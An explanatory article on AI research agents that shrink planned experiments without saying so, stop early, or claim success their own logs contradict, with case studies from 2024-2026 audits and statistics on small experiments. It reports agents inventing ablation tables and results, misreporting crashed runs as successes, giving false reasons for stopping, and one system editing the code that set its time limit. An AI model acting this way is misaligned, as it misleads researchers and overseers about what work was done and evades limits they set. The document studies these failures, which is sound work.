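# Premature success claims and unreported cuts to experiments by AI research agents

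## What counts as an unreported reduction or a premature success claim?

An AI research agent is a language model that plans, codes, runs and writes up experiments through software tools, with little or no human help. Machine learning suits such agents well because its experiments are programs. Since 2024 developers have built agents that carry a study from the first idea to a finished paper. The papers usually look normal, but people who read the logs keep finding the same problems. Some agents shrink the planned experiment to fit the available time or money and don't report the cut in the paper. Some stop when they still have work to do and the means to do it, or claim a success that their own files contradict.

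### What an agent does in a run

A language model by itself only produces text. Software called a scaffold (or harness) turns that text into commands, gives the model tools, memory and a budget, and runs it in a loop. The budget limits clock time, computing hardware, and the money or tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) that the model itself may use. A run is one complete attempt at a task. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), calls a system autonomous if the system, rather than a human, selects the next action in at least one stage of the research.

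An AI research agent's core job is to repeatedly change the code, run an experiment, read the result and decide what to try next. In *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an early example, the agent lists experiments and runs them in order. If one crashes or takes too long, the agent gets the error message and may try to repair the code up to four times. After each experiment it takes notes and revises the plan, for at most five rounds, and then writes the paper from its notes and figures. A cut that the agent left out of its notes can easily be left out of the paper too.

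Newer runs are longer. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides each run into six stages, from planning and literature search through execution and analysis to writing and a final self-review of the agent's own report. Its runs averaged 92 steps. A single run in *AutoSFT* (2026), where an agent searches for good training data for a small language model, took 877 model calls over eleven and a half hours, long enough that the scaffold repeatedly compressed the agent's working memory. At the end of a run, its artifacts remain: code, logs, data, checkpoints (saved copies of the trained model) and reports.

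### Research without an answer key

A shortcut is easy to catch when someone other than the agent measures the results. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that edit training code while an outside evaluator controls the measurements, so an agent can't improve a bad run's score by describing the run favorably. Proof assistants provide an even stricter check in mathematics because they accept or reject formal proofs mechanically.

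Much research has no built-in check on whether the agent has succeeded. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish verifiable tasks, in which an agent improves a fixed metric, from open-ended ones, in which it has to choose the hypotheses and decide what evidence would settle the question. Seventy of the hundred tasks that Fei and colleagues set were open-ended in this sense, and the environment gave the agent no signal of whether it was getting closer. If nobody knows the answer yet, a number in a table looks the same whether it came from all of the planned data or a tenth of it.

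A program can run without errors and still meet none of the requirements for faithfully reproducing an experiment. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that reproduce published experiments, lists these requirements. The code must implement the method as the original paper describes it. The data, training and baselines must stay relevant to the original experiment. The design must test the central claim at the scale the agent's resources allow, and the results must count as evidence for or against that claim.

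The evidence that would expose a shortcut is usually in the run's artifacts. Fei and colleagues note that a shortcut shows up as a disagreement between the report and the files on disk, and outsiders often never get those files. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues classified, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces that a reader would need to reproduce a run. The sample is small, but the people classifying the systems agreed more about what each one had released than about more interpretive matters such as its autonomy.

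### An experiment that costs four times its budget

Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate. (The numbers here are invented.) The dataset the model learns from holds 50,000 labelled photographs, and the plan calls for 20 epochs, or full training passes over the dataset. The baseline for comparison is the same classifier trained in the ordinary way. The new method has two components, a new formula for scoring the model's errors and a new way of distorting the photographs before training. The plan also includes two ablations, which are reruns with one component removed to show whether that component causes the result. Counting the baseline and the full method, the agent has four variants to train.

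Chance also plays a part, because training starts from random values. The seed is the number that fixes this randomness, and repeating the training with several seeds shows how much the results vary by luck. The plan asks for five seeds per variant. Each training takes 2 GPU-hours, meaning one graphics processor working for two hours, so the bill is

4 variants × 5 seeds × 2 GPU-hours = 40 GPU-hours.

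The budget is 10. It pays for five of the twenty trainings.

Real experiments can need more compute. Kirgis and colleagues logged a language-model experiment that used about 7 GPU-hours per seed, and at that rate the example's plan would need 140 GPU-hours. The agent in the example has several options. The compute estimates below assume that training time grows in proportion to the number of epochs and images.

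| What the agent does | What it then runs | GPU-hours | What the experiment loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one seed | 4 variants, 1 seed each | 8 | Any measure of luck |
| Trains for fewer epochs | 4 variants, 5 seeds, 5 epochs instead of 20 | 10 | Evidence about fully trained models |
| Takes a subset of the data | 4 variants, 5 seeds, 12,500 photographs | 10 | Evidence about the full dataset |
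| Drops the ablations | 2 variants, 2 seeds each | 8 | The answer to which component matters, and three of the five seeds |
| Stops | Whatever has finished so far | Under 10 | Everything still outstanding |
| Asks for more compute | The full plan, if someone agrees | 40 | Nothing |

Even after the agent drops the ablations, two variants with five seeds take 20 GPU-hours, so it has to cut seeds too. In practice, cuts tend to come in combinations like this.

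An agent can ask for more time only if someone is there to answer. Fei and colleagues' agents worked without human intervention. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents submitted drafts with a list of what they would do given more time, and the researchers granted another 24 hours. When the AI Scientist's experiments ran over the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code that set the limit.

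### Three questions about a smaller experiment

None of the cuts in the table is misconduct in itself. Researchers often scale experiments down. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) list unauthorised cuts among the weaknesses of research agents, but they grant that such changes can be reasonable. Whether a smaller experiment is honest depends on whether the agent changed the plan, disclosed the change and adjusted the conclusion.

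Many small runs, such as pilots done before the real experiment, don't change the plan. The framework that Yu and colleagues built starts with a pilot on 5 to 10 samples to check that the data load and there is enough memory. Some technical repairs also leave the plan intact. If the graphics processor runs out of memory, the agent can process the photographs in smaller groups and add up the corrections from several groups before it updates the model, which keeps the experiment essentially the same. Shrinking every photograph from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64 would also fix the error, but it would change the data the model learns from.

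It also matters who wrote the plan. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, a scientist specified what each study had to contain, so an agent that substituted an easier comparison was overruling the person who set the task. In a more open-ended study, the agent writes the plan itself and may have good reasons to revise it, for instance when one result makes the next experiment pointless. Such revisions are acceptable as long as the agent tells the reader about them.

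Disclosure has to be in the final report, where a reader will look; a remark in the logs is not enough. An agent's running commentary is also unreliable. In two rounds of the *AutoSFT* run, the agent's description of what it was doing did not match its actual plan, so the researchers ignored its account and worked out each move by comparing successive data recipes.

The conclusion then has to be narrowed to match the smaller experiment. With one seed per variant, the agent in the example can write that the method scored higher than the baseline in a single training run of each, but not that it reliably improves accuracy, since another seed might reverse the order. Lu and colleagues did this properly. They deliberately kept their test experiments small, with three seeds on one text dataset and one seed on each of two others. They disclosed this and advised readers to treat the resulting papers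 as hints of promising ideas rather than take their content at face value.

An unreported reduction is a cut to the planned experiment, whether in data, epochs, seeds, baselines or ablations, that the final report does not disclose. Such a cut counts whatever the motive, and even if the conclusion is correct. A new method may really be better, but the report would still mislead readers about how much evidence there is.

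An agent can also disclose a cut and still draw a conclusion that the reduced experiment doesn't support. For example, it might mention in its methods section that it ran a single seed, but write "consistently better" in the abstract. Fei and colleagues saw agents do much the same, noting a limitation in one part of the paper without changing the main claim in another. The fault in such cases is the claim, since the agent reported the reduction.

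Published counts do not always follow these definitions. Yu and colleagues, who audited 30 reproduction runs, use the term "silent protocol degradation" for something close to an unreported reduction. Lee and colleagues' "self-directed scope reduction" is broader because it covers any unauthorised cut, including those the agent reports, so adding the two counts together would be a mistake.

### Stopping early and claiming success

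A premature stop occurs when a run ends with the goal unmet and usable budget remaining. The agent in the example might train the method and the baseline once each, see the method ahead, and start writing with 6 GPU-hours left. One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues spent its whole $3,000 allowance for model use in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. That was bad budgeting rather than a premature stop, because the agent couldn't use the remaining time without money for the model.

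An agent can stop prematurely and still be honest if it reports that the question remains open. An unsupported success claim states that a goal was met or a result found when the run's own artifacts do not support it. In the example, the agent writes that the method wins across five seeds, but the logs contain only one. The two faults often occur together, and Yu and colleagues include both in their category "incomplete execution", in which the agent halts early and claims full validation. One of their agents, reproducing an image-generation method, evaluated one of the three required configurations and skipped the comparison with the baselines.

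Fei and colleagues distinguish overclaiming, where the agent ran the experiment but its conclusion goes beyond the results, from claims that no run supports. They consider the second kind more serious because the agent is reporting work it did not do. An agent can make either kind of claim without cutting the experiment. The AI Scientist, for example, once completed a comparison and reported the correct numbers, but called a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better.

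Fabrication and reward hacking are related faults that need separate names. Fabrication means presenting numbers that did not come from any run, as when an agent skips the ablations but still reports a table of ablation results. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task, as when an agent that should learn to solve equations from data copies the exact solution from the instructions. However, the term "reward hacking" has no settled use. Kirgis and colleagues apply it to hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more compelling conclusion, and they found no significant case of it in runs that ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. A run can therefore stop prematurely and still be found free of reward hacking.

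### From the first AI scientists to the audits of 2026

Earlier systems for automating science left less room for such behaviour. Ding and colleagues trace them back to the "Robot Scientist" of 2004, which ran experiments in yeast genetics. It belonged to a line of systems that logged their hypotheses in machine-readable form so that others could audit each claim. Language models made it possible to automate the rest of the work, including the writing, but systems built on them did not necessarily keep such records.

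Lu and colleagues described an early form of the problem in August 2024, when they presented the AI Scientist as the first system to cover machine learning research from idea to paper. They had instructed the system always to include confidence intervals and ablation studies. Because of computing limits, it did not always run the extra experiments, and in some of those cases it invented an entire ablation table. They classed this as rare and reported that explicitly telling the system to include only results it had observed resolved the problem. Both the demand for ablations and the shortage of compute came from the people who built the system.

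A year later, the concern was mostly with flawed methods. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) documented four failures in AI scientist systems: unsuitable benchmarks, leakage of test data, misuse of metrics, and selecting favourable results after the fact. It did not include cuts made to fit a budget among them.

Unreported reductions and premature success claims became visible in 2026, when auditors started checking whole runs against the resulting papers. Fei and colleagues collected 800 runs and compared two automated judges with human experts on 50 of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with the experts was 0.53 for a judge given only the transcript and 0.75 for a judge that could also open the code, logs and data. The second judge also had a detailed rubric, so access to the files may not explain the whole gap.

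The most recent audit also found the worst results. Lee and colleagues gave nine agents 15 unsolved problems from scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, and set no time limit. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed the integrity check, which a single violation was enough to fail, and 68 contained false claims of completed work. Six of the nine agents produced no passing papers, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead would need confirmation from a different grader.

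## How do agents shrink experiments without reporting it?

Most of the documented cuts begin with an ordinary technical failure, such as the graphics processor running out of memory, a training run hitting a time limit, or a file failing to download. The agent can fix the cause or change the experiment to avoid the problem. Changing the experiment is often quicker, and the program runs either way.

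### From a crash to a clean exit

When a program finishes, it returns an exit code, which is zero if the program met no error. A coding agent gets this code after every attempt, but the code is the same whether the program ran the planned experiment or a much smaller one. Yu and colleagues argue that agents that run into difficulty aim for an exit code of zero rather than for scientific accuracy.

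The image classifier from the earlier example can illustrate the steps (the details are again invented). The configuration file specifies 50,000 full-size photographs and 20 epochs. The first attempt runs out of memory, so the agent shrinks every photograph. The next attempt hits the time limit, so the agent reduces the epochs to five. The program then exits with code zero and writes an accuracy to a results file, which doesn't record either change. When the agent writes the report, it copies the accuracy from the results file and the description of the experiment from the plan, which still lists 20 epochs. The report is false, but the agent made each edit to fix a bug and never had to decide to mislead anyone.

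Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe a real case that followed most of this pattern. They had a pipeline of language-model agents attempt four machine learning papers, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the experiments. One project was meant to connect a world model, a network that learns to predict how an environment will respond to actions, to a planner that searches a tree of possible futures, and to train the two together. But the planner could handle only one situation at a time, and the training code fed it many at once. The program completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, and the cloud service's time limits kept ending the job.

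Claude Code then dropped the tree search and rewrote the training script to use actor-critic, a simpler standard method in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. It also ran the experiment with a single seed.

The agent recorded the rewrite in its log, where it described the new script as "vastly more efficient" and faithful to the project's core idea of joint training. But the method was still called "Stochastic-DTS", even though it no longer performed differentiable tree search (DTS). A separate evaluation agent called the name a misnomer and recommended documenting the change openly. The project failed at that stage and never became a paper, so no reader was misled. However, a paper written from the method's name and the original plan would have described an experiment that never took place.

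Trehan and Chopra think the coding agent treated a long training time as an error to repair. They saw the same drift in long coding jobs with no time limit, where the agent sometimes implemented something simpler or ran the program in "sample" or "test" mode, which caused failures later in the pipeline. In another of their projects, on teaching agents to cooperate in the card game Hanabi, the model had to fit a complex implementation into one file, and two runs produced stripped-down versions instead. The model was honest about this, but in notes in the code rather than in a report. In one file it described the code as a quick "skeleton" with the heavy computation behind an optional setting, and in the other it warned against expecting impressive scores.

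Even when an agent discloses a cut, later stages of the pipeline can leave it out. Trehan and Chopra found that their evaluation agents relied on report files written during the experiments instead of examining the raw logs, and they trace some overlooked failures to this. If the coding agent's summary omits a cut, everyone who works from it will omit the cut too.

An agent may cut an experiment because of a limit that isn't real. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) documents four instances in which an agent confused processor time with elapsed time. Processor time is added up across all the processor's cores, so sixteen busy cores accumulate sixteen hours of it in one hour. The agents concluded that their scripts had been running 13 to 42 times longer than they had, and ended the training early. In another trial, an agent stopped a training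 run after three epochs because it had supposedly "plateaued", then switched to a method that did worse at first and let it continue. An agent that believes its misreading could disclose the cut in good faith and still give a false reason for it.

### Thirty reproductions and five kinds of shortcut

Yu and colleagues give the most detailed count of such behaviour. They attempted to reproduce 30 well-known methods from 12 areas of machine learning, with one run per method. By their measure, 93% of the runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 (43%) were free of shortcuts. The other 17 runs had 33 problems, which the researchers sorted into five classes.

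| Class | Runs | What goes wrong | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method integrity collapse | 5 | The agent omits the core method or puts something trivial in its place | In a system that answers questions from retrieved documents (RAG), a string lookup replaced the text generator |
| Silent protocol degradation | 6 | The agent changes the experimental setup without authorisation | The pretrained weights of PEGASUS, a summarization model, failed to download, so the agent trained it from scratch |
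| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | 4 | The code works, but the small scale reverses the method's advantage | In small runs, simple encoders beat U-Net, a network for outlining structures in medical images; SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images, is listed with it |
| Quantitative key mismatch | 2 | The numbers are right but carry non-standard labels | DPR, a document search method, had correct scores under unexpected names |
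| Incomplete execution | 16 | The agent halts early and claims full validation | For DDIM, an image generator, the agent evaluated one of three required configurations |

The classes overlap a great deal. Sixteen of the 17 affected runs were incomplete, and only four of those had no other problem.

The PEGASUS run shows how the problems build on each other. The original model's strength came from extensive pretraining, and a researcher would normally start from the published weights. When the download failed, the agent started from random values and trained for three epochs on 50,000 samples. PEGASUS then scored 32% below one rival model and 55% below another, although the original paper had ranked it at the top. The run also left out one of the paper's main datasets. It had tested how quickly an untrained network learns to summarize, and the result had little bearing on the value of the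 pretraining. (The next section covers why small experiments can reverse a ranking in this way.)

The run on PPO, a method for training agents by trial and error, contains the clearest false report. The plan included nine training runs on simulated robots, which need continuous control (smoothly varying movements), but all nine crashed. The agent claimed success at continuous control anyway, without reporting the reduction. It based this claim only on CartPole, a toy problem in which the only moves are pushes to the left or right, and it had no data for the two methods that PPO was supposed to beat.

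### How far the counts can be trusted

Yu and colleagues compared five systems, ranging from a bare language model to Claude Code and their own framework, ABE-Ralph. The class counts appear to cover only the 30 runs made under ABE-Ralph, which holds the agent to a written contract and checks the run against it. The shortcuts therefore happened in a system designed to prevent them, and agents without such checks might do worse. The researchers write that Claude Code often removed network layers or lowered image resolution so that its runs would finish without errors, but they don't break those runs down by class, so the two systems can't be compared on this point.

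The conditions may also have made cuts more likely. The one contract that Yu and colleagues print in full, for DPR, specifies a laptop graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory and at most 18 GPU-hours. The assigned task is a "reduced-scale" reproduction, and the plan explicitly includes smaller batches and fewer epochs. If the other contracts had similar terms, some of the smaller experiments were authorised from the start. Some of the missing work may also have been infeasible. An agent on such a laptop could hardly be expected to train on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, but it should still have reported the omission.

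The biggest gap in the study is that it doesn't show whether the agents disclosed what they left out. By definition, the agent in an "incomplete execution" run claims full validation. But the case notes mostly just list what was missing, such as a standard dataset for the object detector YOLO, or the scores that show where PatchCore, a method for finding defects in manufactured goods, had located a defect. They don't record what the agent told its readers about these omissions. An agent that listed the missing dataset as a limitation could have been put in the same class as one that hid it. The 16 incomplete runs are therefore an upper limit on the number of runs with undisclosed omissions of this kind, and the true number could be much lower.

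The word "silent" has a similar problem, because a program assigned the classes by searching the verification results for certain phrases, and "from scratch" was one of the phrases for silent protocol degradation. The verification included a language model that read the agent's report. If the agent had disclosed the training from scratch in that report, the change wasn't silent, but the phrase search could still label it that way.

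Even if all six of these changes went unreported, most of them were not cuts to data or training. Yu and colleagues describe the class as agents quietly reducing settings such as batch size and number of epochs. Among the individual cases, only two clearly fit:

- PEGASUS, with its three epochs on 50,000 samples.
- ViT, an image classifier that relies on large-scale pretraining. The agent trained it from scratch on a small dataset, and its accuracy fell by 20 percentage points.

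The other four runs have different faults. In one, the agent left out the deliberately difficult wrong answers that the search model ColBERT learns from. In another, it used non-standard settings for the object detector Faster R-CNN. In a third, it misconfigured the test of whether GraphSAGE, a method for network data, can handle parts of a network it has not seen before. In the fourth, the PPO run, it claimed success on experiments that had crashed. These faults are real, but an estimate of how often agents secretly cut the data or the epochs should start from two runs in 30 rather than six.

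The sample is also small, so a standard 95% confidence interval around six runs in 30 is wide, from about 10% to 37%. That interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the researchers didn't choose these methods at random. All 30 are classics that probably appear many times in a language model's training data, which may make them easier to reproduce than new work.

Two of the classes include problems that few people would call shortcuts. The "key mismatch" class covers a file-format error, as in one run where the agent wrote "acc" but the checking program expected "accuracy". Removing this class lowers the total from 33 problems to 31 but leaves the number of affected runs at 17, because both runs in it had other problems. The "method integrity collapse" class includes one run on an improved image generator because training was unstable and the expected gain in quality didn't appear,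 which sounds like an honest failed replication.

Finally, several of the headline examples don't match the case notes in the appendix:

| Method | In the main text | In the case notes |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | The agent replaced the text generator with a string lookup | The generator ran, but answered from memory when retrieval failed: 1.8% correct, against 42.1% with retrieval |
| DPR | The example of a key mismatch | A clean run |
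| SimCLR | Small scale inverted the conclusion | The baselines never ran, and the agent settled for showing that the method beat chance |
| DDIM | One of three configurations evaluated | Four of twelve planned conditions completed, with one seed |

The accounts of SimCLR contradict each other, because it can't have lost to baselines that never ran. The DDIM accounts might both be true if the researchers were counting different things, but the accounts of RAG and DPR are hard to reconcile. The class totals depend on the same judgments, so each could easily be off by one or two. The study is good evidence that programs can run without errors while the experiment falls well short of the plan, but much weaker evidence of how often agents fail to report the shortfall.

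### What agents disclosed in other studies

The cuts are often legitimate. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes agents that ran quick pilot experiments only to choose the most promising of several candidate solutions to run next. Under limits of 5 and 30 minutes, the agents used subsets of the data, trained for fewer epochs and dropped ensembles, which combine several models for better accuracy. They picked the right candidate 78.5% of the time with a 5-minute limit, 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours.

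Task designers can also shrink an experiment in advance. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 recent conference papers. For each paper, it used the reported configuration that needed the least computation while still establishing the central claim, and it allowed enough computing time to run it. This gave agents less reason to shrink the experiment further, and a run that substituted another value for the required measurement scored zero. The most common agent error, found in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing a new version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An agent that skips this check may not notice, and so may not report, that its version differs from the original.

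Agents sometimes disclose a cut but misstate the reason for it. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents reproduce machine learning papers, reports that most models in its basic scaffold deliberately submitted early. They usually claimed that their instructions asked for a partial reproduction, but the task was to reproduce the whole paper. A reader would know that the work was partial but would blame the person who set the task.

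Experts who read agents' logs for the astrophysics benchmark *ReplicationBench* (2025) found that agents often submitted early and wrongly cited computational limits, which was especially common with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Agents also intentionally implemented simplified versions of a paper's core method, in some cases even when the task spelled out the complete procedure. Occasionally they claimed to have followed procedures they had not, such as inspecting data by eye. The models in both benchmarks are more than a year old, and the findings describe patterns without giving rates, so we can infer little from them about how common the behaviour is today.

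In the worst cases, the agent makes up results and doesn't disclose it. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had Claude Code run experiments for ten open-ended research tasks, and in eight of them the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. The logs show that often the program had crashed or required software was missing, and the agent generated plausible results instead of reporting the failure. By the definitions used here, this is fabrication rather than an unreported reduction, but it starts from the same kind of obstacle.

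The figure of eight in ten is limited evidence because it relies on an automated judge, ten tasks that the researchers chose by hand because they suited the test, and an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. More worryingly, the behaviour persisted when the instructions explicitly told the agent not to fabricate results. The AI Scientist paper had reported a year earlier that a similar instruction stopped its system from inventing tables. One possible explanation is that the AI Scientist's inventions filled gaps in a paper that otherwise had real results, whereas an agent whose main experiment has crashed has nothing real to report. Neither study tested this.

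*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which compares ways to present a paper to an agent, adds two cases. In both, the agent was given the ordinary format, couldn't complete the training, and reported plausible values that it had never computed. A judge who didn't know which format the agent had used caught both. Skipped ablations are harder to find in these records than cut data or missing baselines. None of the case notes by Yu and colleagues describes one, and the clearest example is still the ablation table that the AI Scientist made up in 2024. Agents may rarely skip ablations, but a missing ablation is also easy to overlook. Unlike a crashed training run, which leaves an error in the log, an ablation that the agent never started leaves no trace, so an auditor will notice the gap only by comparing the run with the original plan.

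## When does a smaller experiment give the wrong answer?

A smaller experiment often gives the same answer as the full one. The risk of a wrong answer depends on what the agent cut. Running fewer seeds adds random error, which the agent can estimate in advance. Cutting epochs, data or ablations can change the question the experiment answers, and running more seeds won't fix that.

### Five seeds or one

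Suppose the new method really does improve the image classifier's accuracy by 1 percentage point, and that accuracy varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The agent trains n classifiers with each method and compares the averages. Each average has a variance of 1/n and the two variances add, so the difference has a standard error of √(2/n) points.

With five seeds, the standard error is 0.63 points, so the true gain is 1.58 standard errors above zero and the worse method comes out ahead about 6% of the time. With one seed, the standard error is 1.41 points and that rises to 24%.

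A more careful agent would also test whether the difference is statistically significant. The usual two-sided test requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, which gives a 5% false alarm rate when the methods are equally good. The table shows how often the agent would get a significant result, assuming it already knows how much results vary between seeds.

| Seeds per method | GPU-hours for both methods | Worse method looks better | Significant result |
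|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 24% | 11% |
| 2 | 8 | 16% | 17% |
| 5 | 20 | 6% | 35% |
| 16 | 64 | 0.2% | 81% |

The original plan of five seeds was therefore weak. Researchers conventionally aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power of the test), which takes 16 seeds here. With the ablations included, that would take 128 GPU-hours, nearly 13 times the budget. The table also makes small experiments look better than they are, because an agent with only one seed per method can't estimate the variation.

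Small experiments produce false wins and exaggerate true ones. With one seed, a difference has to reach 2.8 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction is at least 2.8 times the true gain of 1 point.

Trying many options and keeping the best makes the exaggeration worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example from GEPA, a program that rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps versions that score well. When GEPA scored them on only 16 examples, the winning version appeared to gain 25 points on each of two tasks, but it gained only 1.6 and 4.1 on fresh data. With 256 examples, the apparent gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the gains on fresh data were 0.8 and 1.9. The noise came from using few test examples rather than few seeds, but the effect is the same. The gains on fresh data did not differ significantly between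 the two setups, so the smaller test mainly inflated the claimed improvement.

We also learn almost nothing from a null result in a small experiment. With one seed, the agent would find no significant difference 95% of the time if the methods were equal, and 89% of the time if the new one were a full point better. These rates are so close that a null result barely favours either possibility. With 16 seeds the rates are 95% and 19%, so a null result would be fairly strong evidence against a 1-point gain. This matters when an agent uses a quick test to decide which ideas to drop, as agents did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues when they rejected hypotheses based on small synthetic datasets.

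### How noisy real training is

The seed variation in the example is modest by the standards of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to that kind of training, applies the standard formula for the number of seeds per method:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, Δ is the gain to detect, and the two constants correspond to the 5% test and 80% power. With the variation measured in the paper, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. These numbers imply a standard deviation of roughly 5 points. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed, so small improvements take a great many seeds to confirm.

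*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes a null result that came from a single unlucky run. In an earlier draft, one training update had succeeded in 0 of 14 held-out trials, and the researchers took this as a limit of the method. When they repeated the training with five seeds, the success rate ranged from 0% to 86%.

Testing the same trained model more thoroughly doesn't remove this kind of noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents with and without memory in a maze-like environment, separates variation between training seeds from variation in the evaluation. More test maps and repeated evaluations reduce evaluation noise, but only repeating the training with new seeds averages out the differences between seeds. In the running example, an agent could test its one classifier on a million photographs and still not know whether its training seed was a lucky one.

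Human researchers also make the mistake of relying on single runs. The project described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first compared one run of each training recipe, assuming, without saying so, that repeating a recipe would give the same score. When the researchers later changed only the seed, they found that training contributed about twice as much variance as the sampling of test questions, which is the only source of variance that an ordinary error bar on a test score covers.

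### Rankings that change with more training

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training. If the curves of two methods cross, the method that leads early finishes behind. An experiment that stops before the crossing ranks the methods in the wrong order, and running more seeds only makes the agent more confident in that ranking.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, found such a crossing between two kinds of language model. An autoregressive model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion model learns to fill in randomly masked tokens, using the text on both sides. The researchers trained 100 models of each kind on small amounts of text, for up to 800 epochs, and measured their loss, a score for prediction errors where lower is better.

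Trained on 100 million tokens, the autoregressive model was far ahead of the diffusion model after one epoch, with a loss of 7.07 against 10.65. It reached its best loss, 3.71, at 50 epochs and then began to overfit, fitting its training text more closely but doing worse on new text. The diffusion model reached 3.55 at 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting. The researchers attribute this to random masking, which they say turns each pass over the same text into a new exercise.

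These figures come from a search over model sizes as well as epochs, so the extra epochs may not account for the whole change. But Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, kept the size fixed at a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found the same crossing. Each model processed 96 billion tokens in total, with varying amounts of repetition. The crossing came later when there was more distinct text, and beyond about 1.5 billion distinct tokens it didn't happen within the experiment, so no fixed number of epochs is long enough for every comparison.

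How the agent shortens training also matters. Most training schedules lower the learning rate, the size of each update to the model, towards the end. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, the rules that turn errors into updates, and found that their loss curves crossed during this final phase, sometimes repeatedly. An agent that stops a 20-epoch schedule after five epochs would miss this phase, whereas a complete five-epoch schedule would include it, so the agent would at least be comparing finished models.

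The optimizers' ranking changed with scale even when the runs were finished. Muon did best with one to four times the standard amount of data for a given model size, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. The speed advantage also shrank as models grew. The fastest optimizers were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A small experiment could therefore identify the best optimizer correctly and still greatly overstate its advantage.

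Wen and colleagues also identify a less visible cut, which is leaving the baseline untuned. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely used recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many of those that papers had claimed for competing optimizers. Tuning takes many training runs, so an agent trying to save compute has an obvious reason to skip it. If the agent spends its effort on the new method and leaves the baseline at its default settings, repeating both with more seeds will reproduce the unfair comparison.

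Using the same training settings for both sides of a comparison isn't always fair either. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), Wang, Wu and Lyu show that small changes to these settings can reverse conclusions about which dataset is better, because each dataset has its own best settings. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) reports similar instability among methods for ordering training examples. Their ranking changes with the training budget, even with results averaged over ten seeds in each of 33 conditions.

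### Effects that need enough data

Learning curves can also cross as the dataset grows. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected curves for 28 learning algorithms on 265 datasets, using many training set sizes. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from the steady improvement with diminishing returns that people usually expect from more data. For a basic neural network, the share was 28%.

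In some cases, performance improved abruptly once the training set reached a certain size. An agent that cut the data below that size would conclude that the algorithm didn't work. In other cases, adding data made performance worse for a while before it recovered, so the result would depend on how much data the agent cut. The database covers tables of data rather than images or text, and these cases may be more or less common with large neural networks.

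Yan and colleagues also tested successive halving, a common way to save compute that tries every candidate on a little data, discards the worst and gives the rest more data. Crossing curves made it harder to pick the best algorithm this way, because the one that would do best with more data could be discarded in an early round.

Large networks generally need more examples before their extra capacity helps, which would explain why a shallower network beat the full U-Net in the small run by Yu and colleagues (their SimCLR case may be similar, if its baselines ran at all). Sometimes a small experiment can't rank the options at all. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that small language models often score at chance on standard benchmarks, and comparing models that all score at chance can't show which training data is better.

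### Right result, wrong explanation

An agent can measure a real improvement and still be wrong about its cause. If it skips the ablations in the image classifier experiment, it might recommend both new components when one is useless.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) shows how misleading a missing ablation can be. This small network drew attention for its score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and its hierarchical design was supposed to explain the result. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, approximately reproduced the score, with 32% on the first version of the test. But *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, which ARC Prize published in August 2025, reports that the hierarchical design made little difference compared with an ordinary transformer of similar size. A less documented outer loop, which repeatedly refines the answer, contributed much more.

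*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports a related finding about another small puzzle-solving network. Taking a vote over a thousand sampled answers raised the network's score by 10.75 points over a single attempt. Without that comparison, a reader could easily credit the whole score to the network's design.

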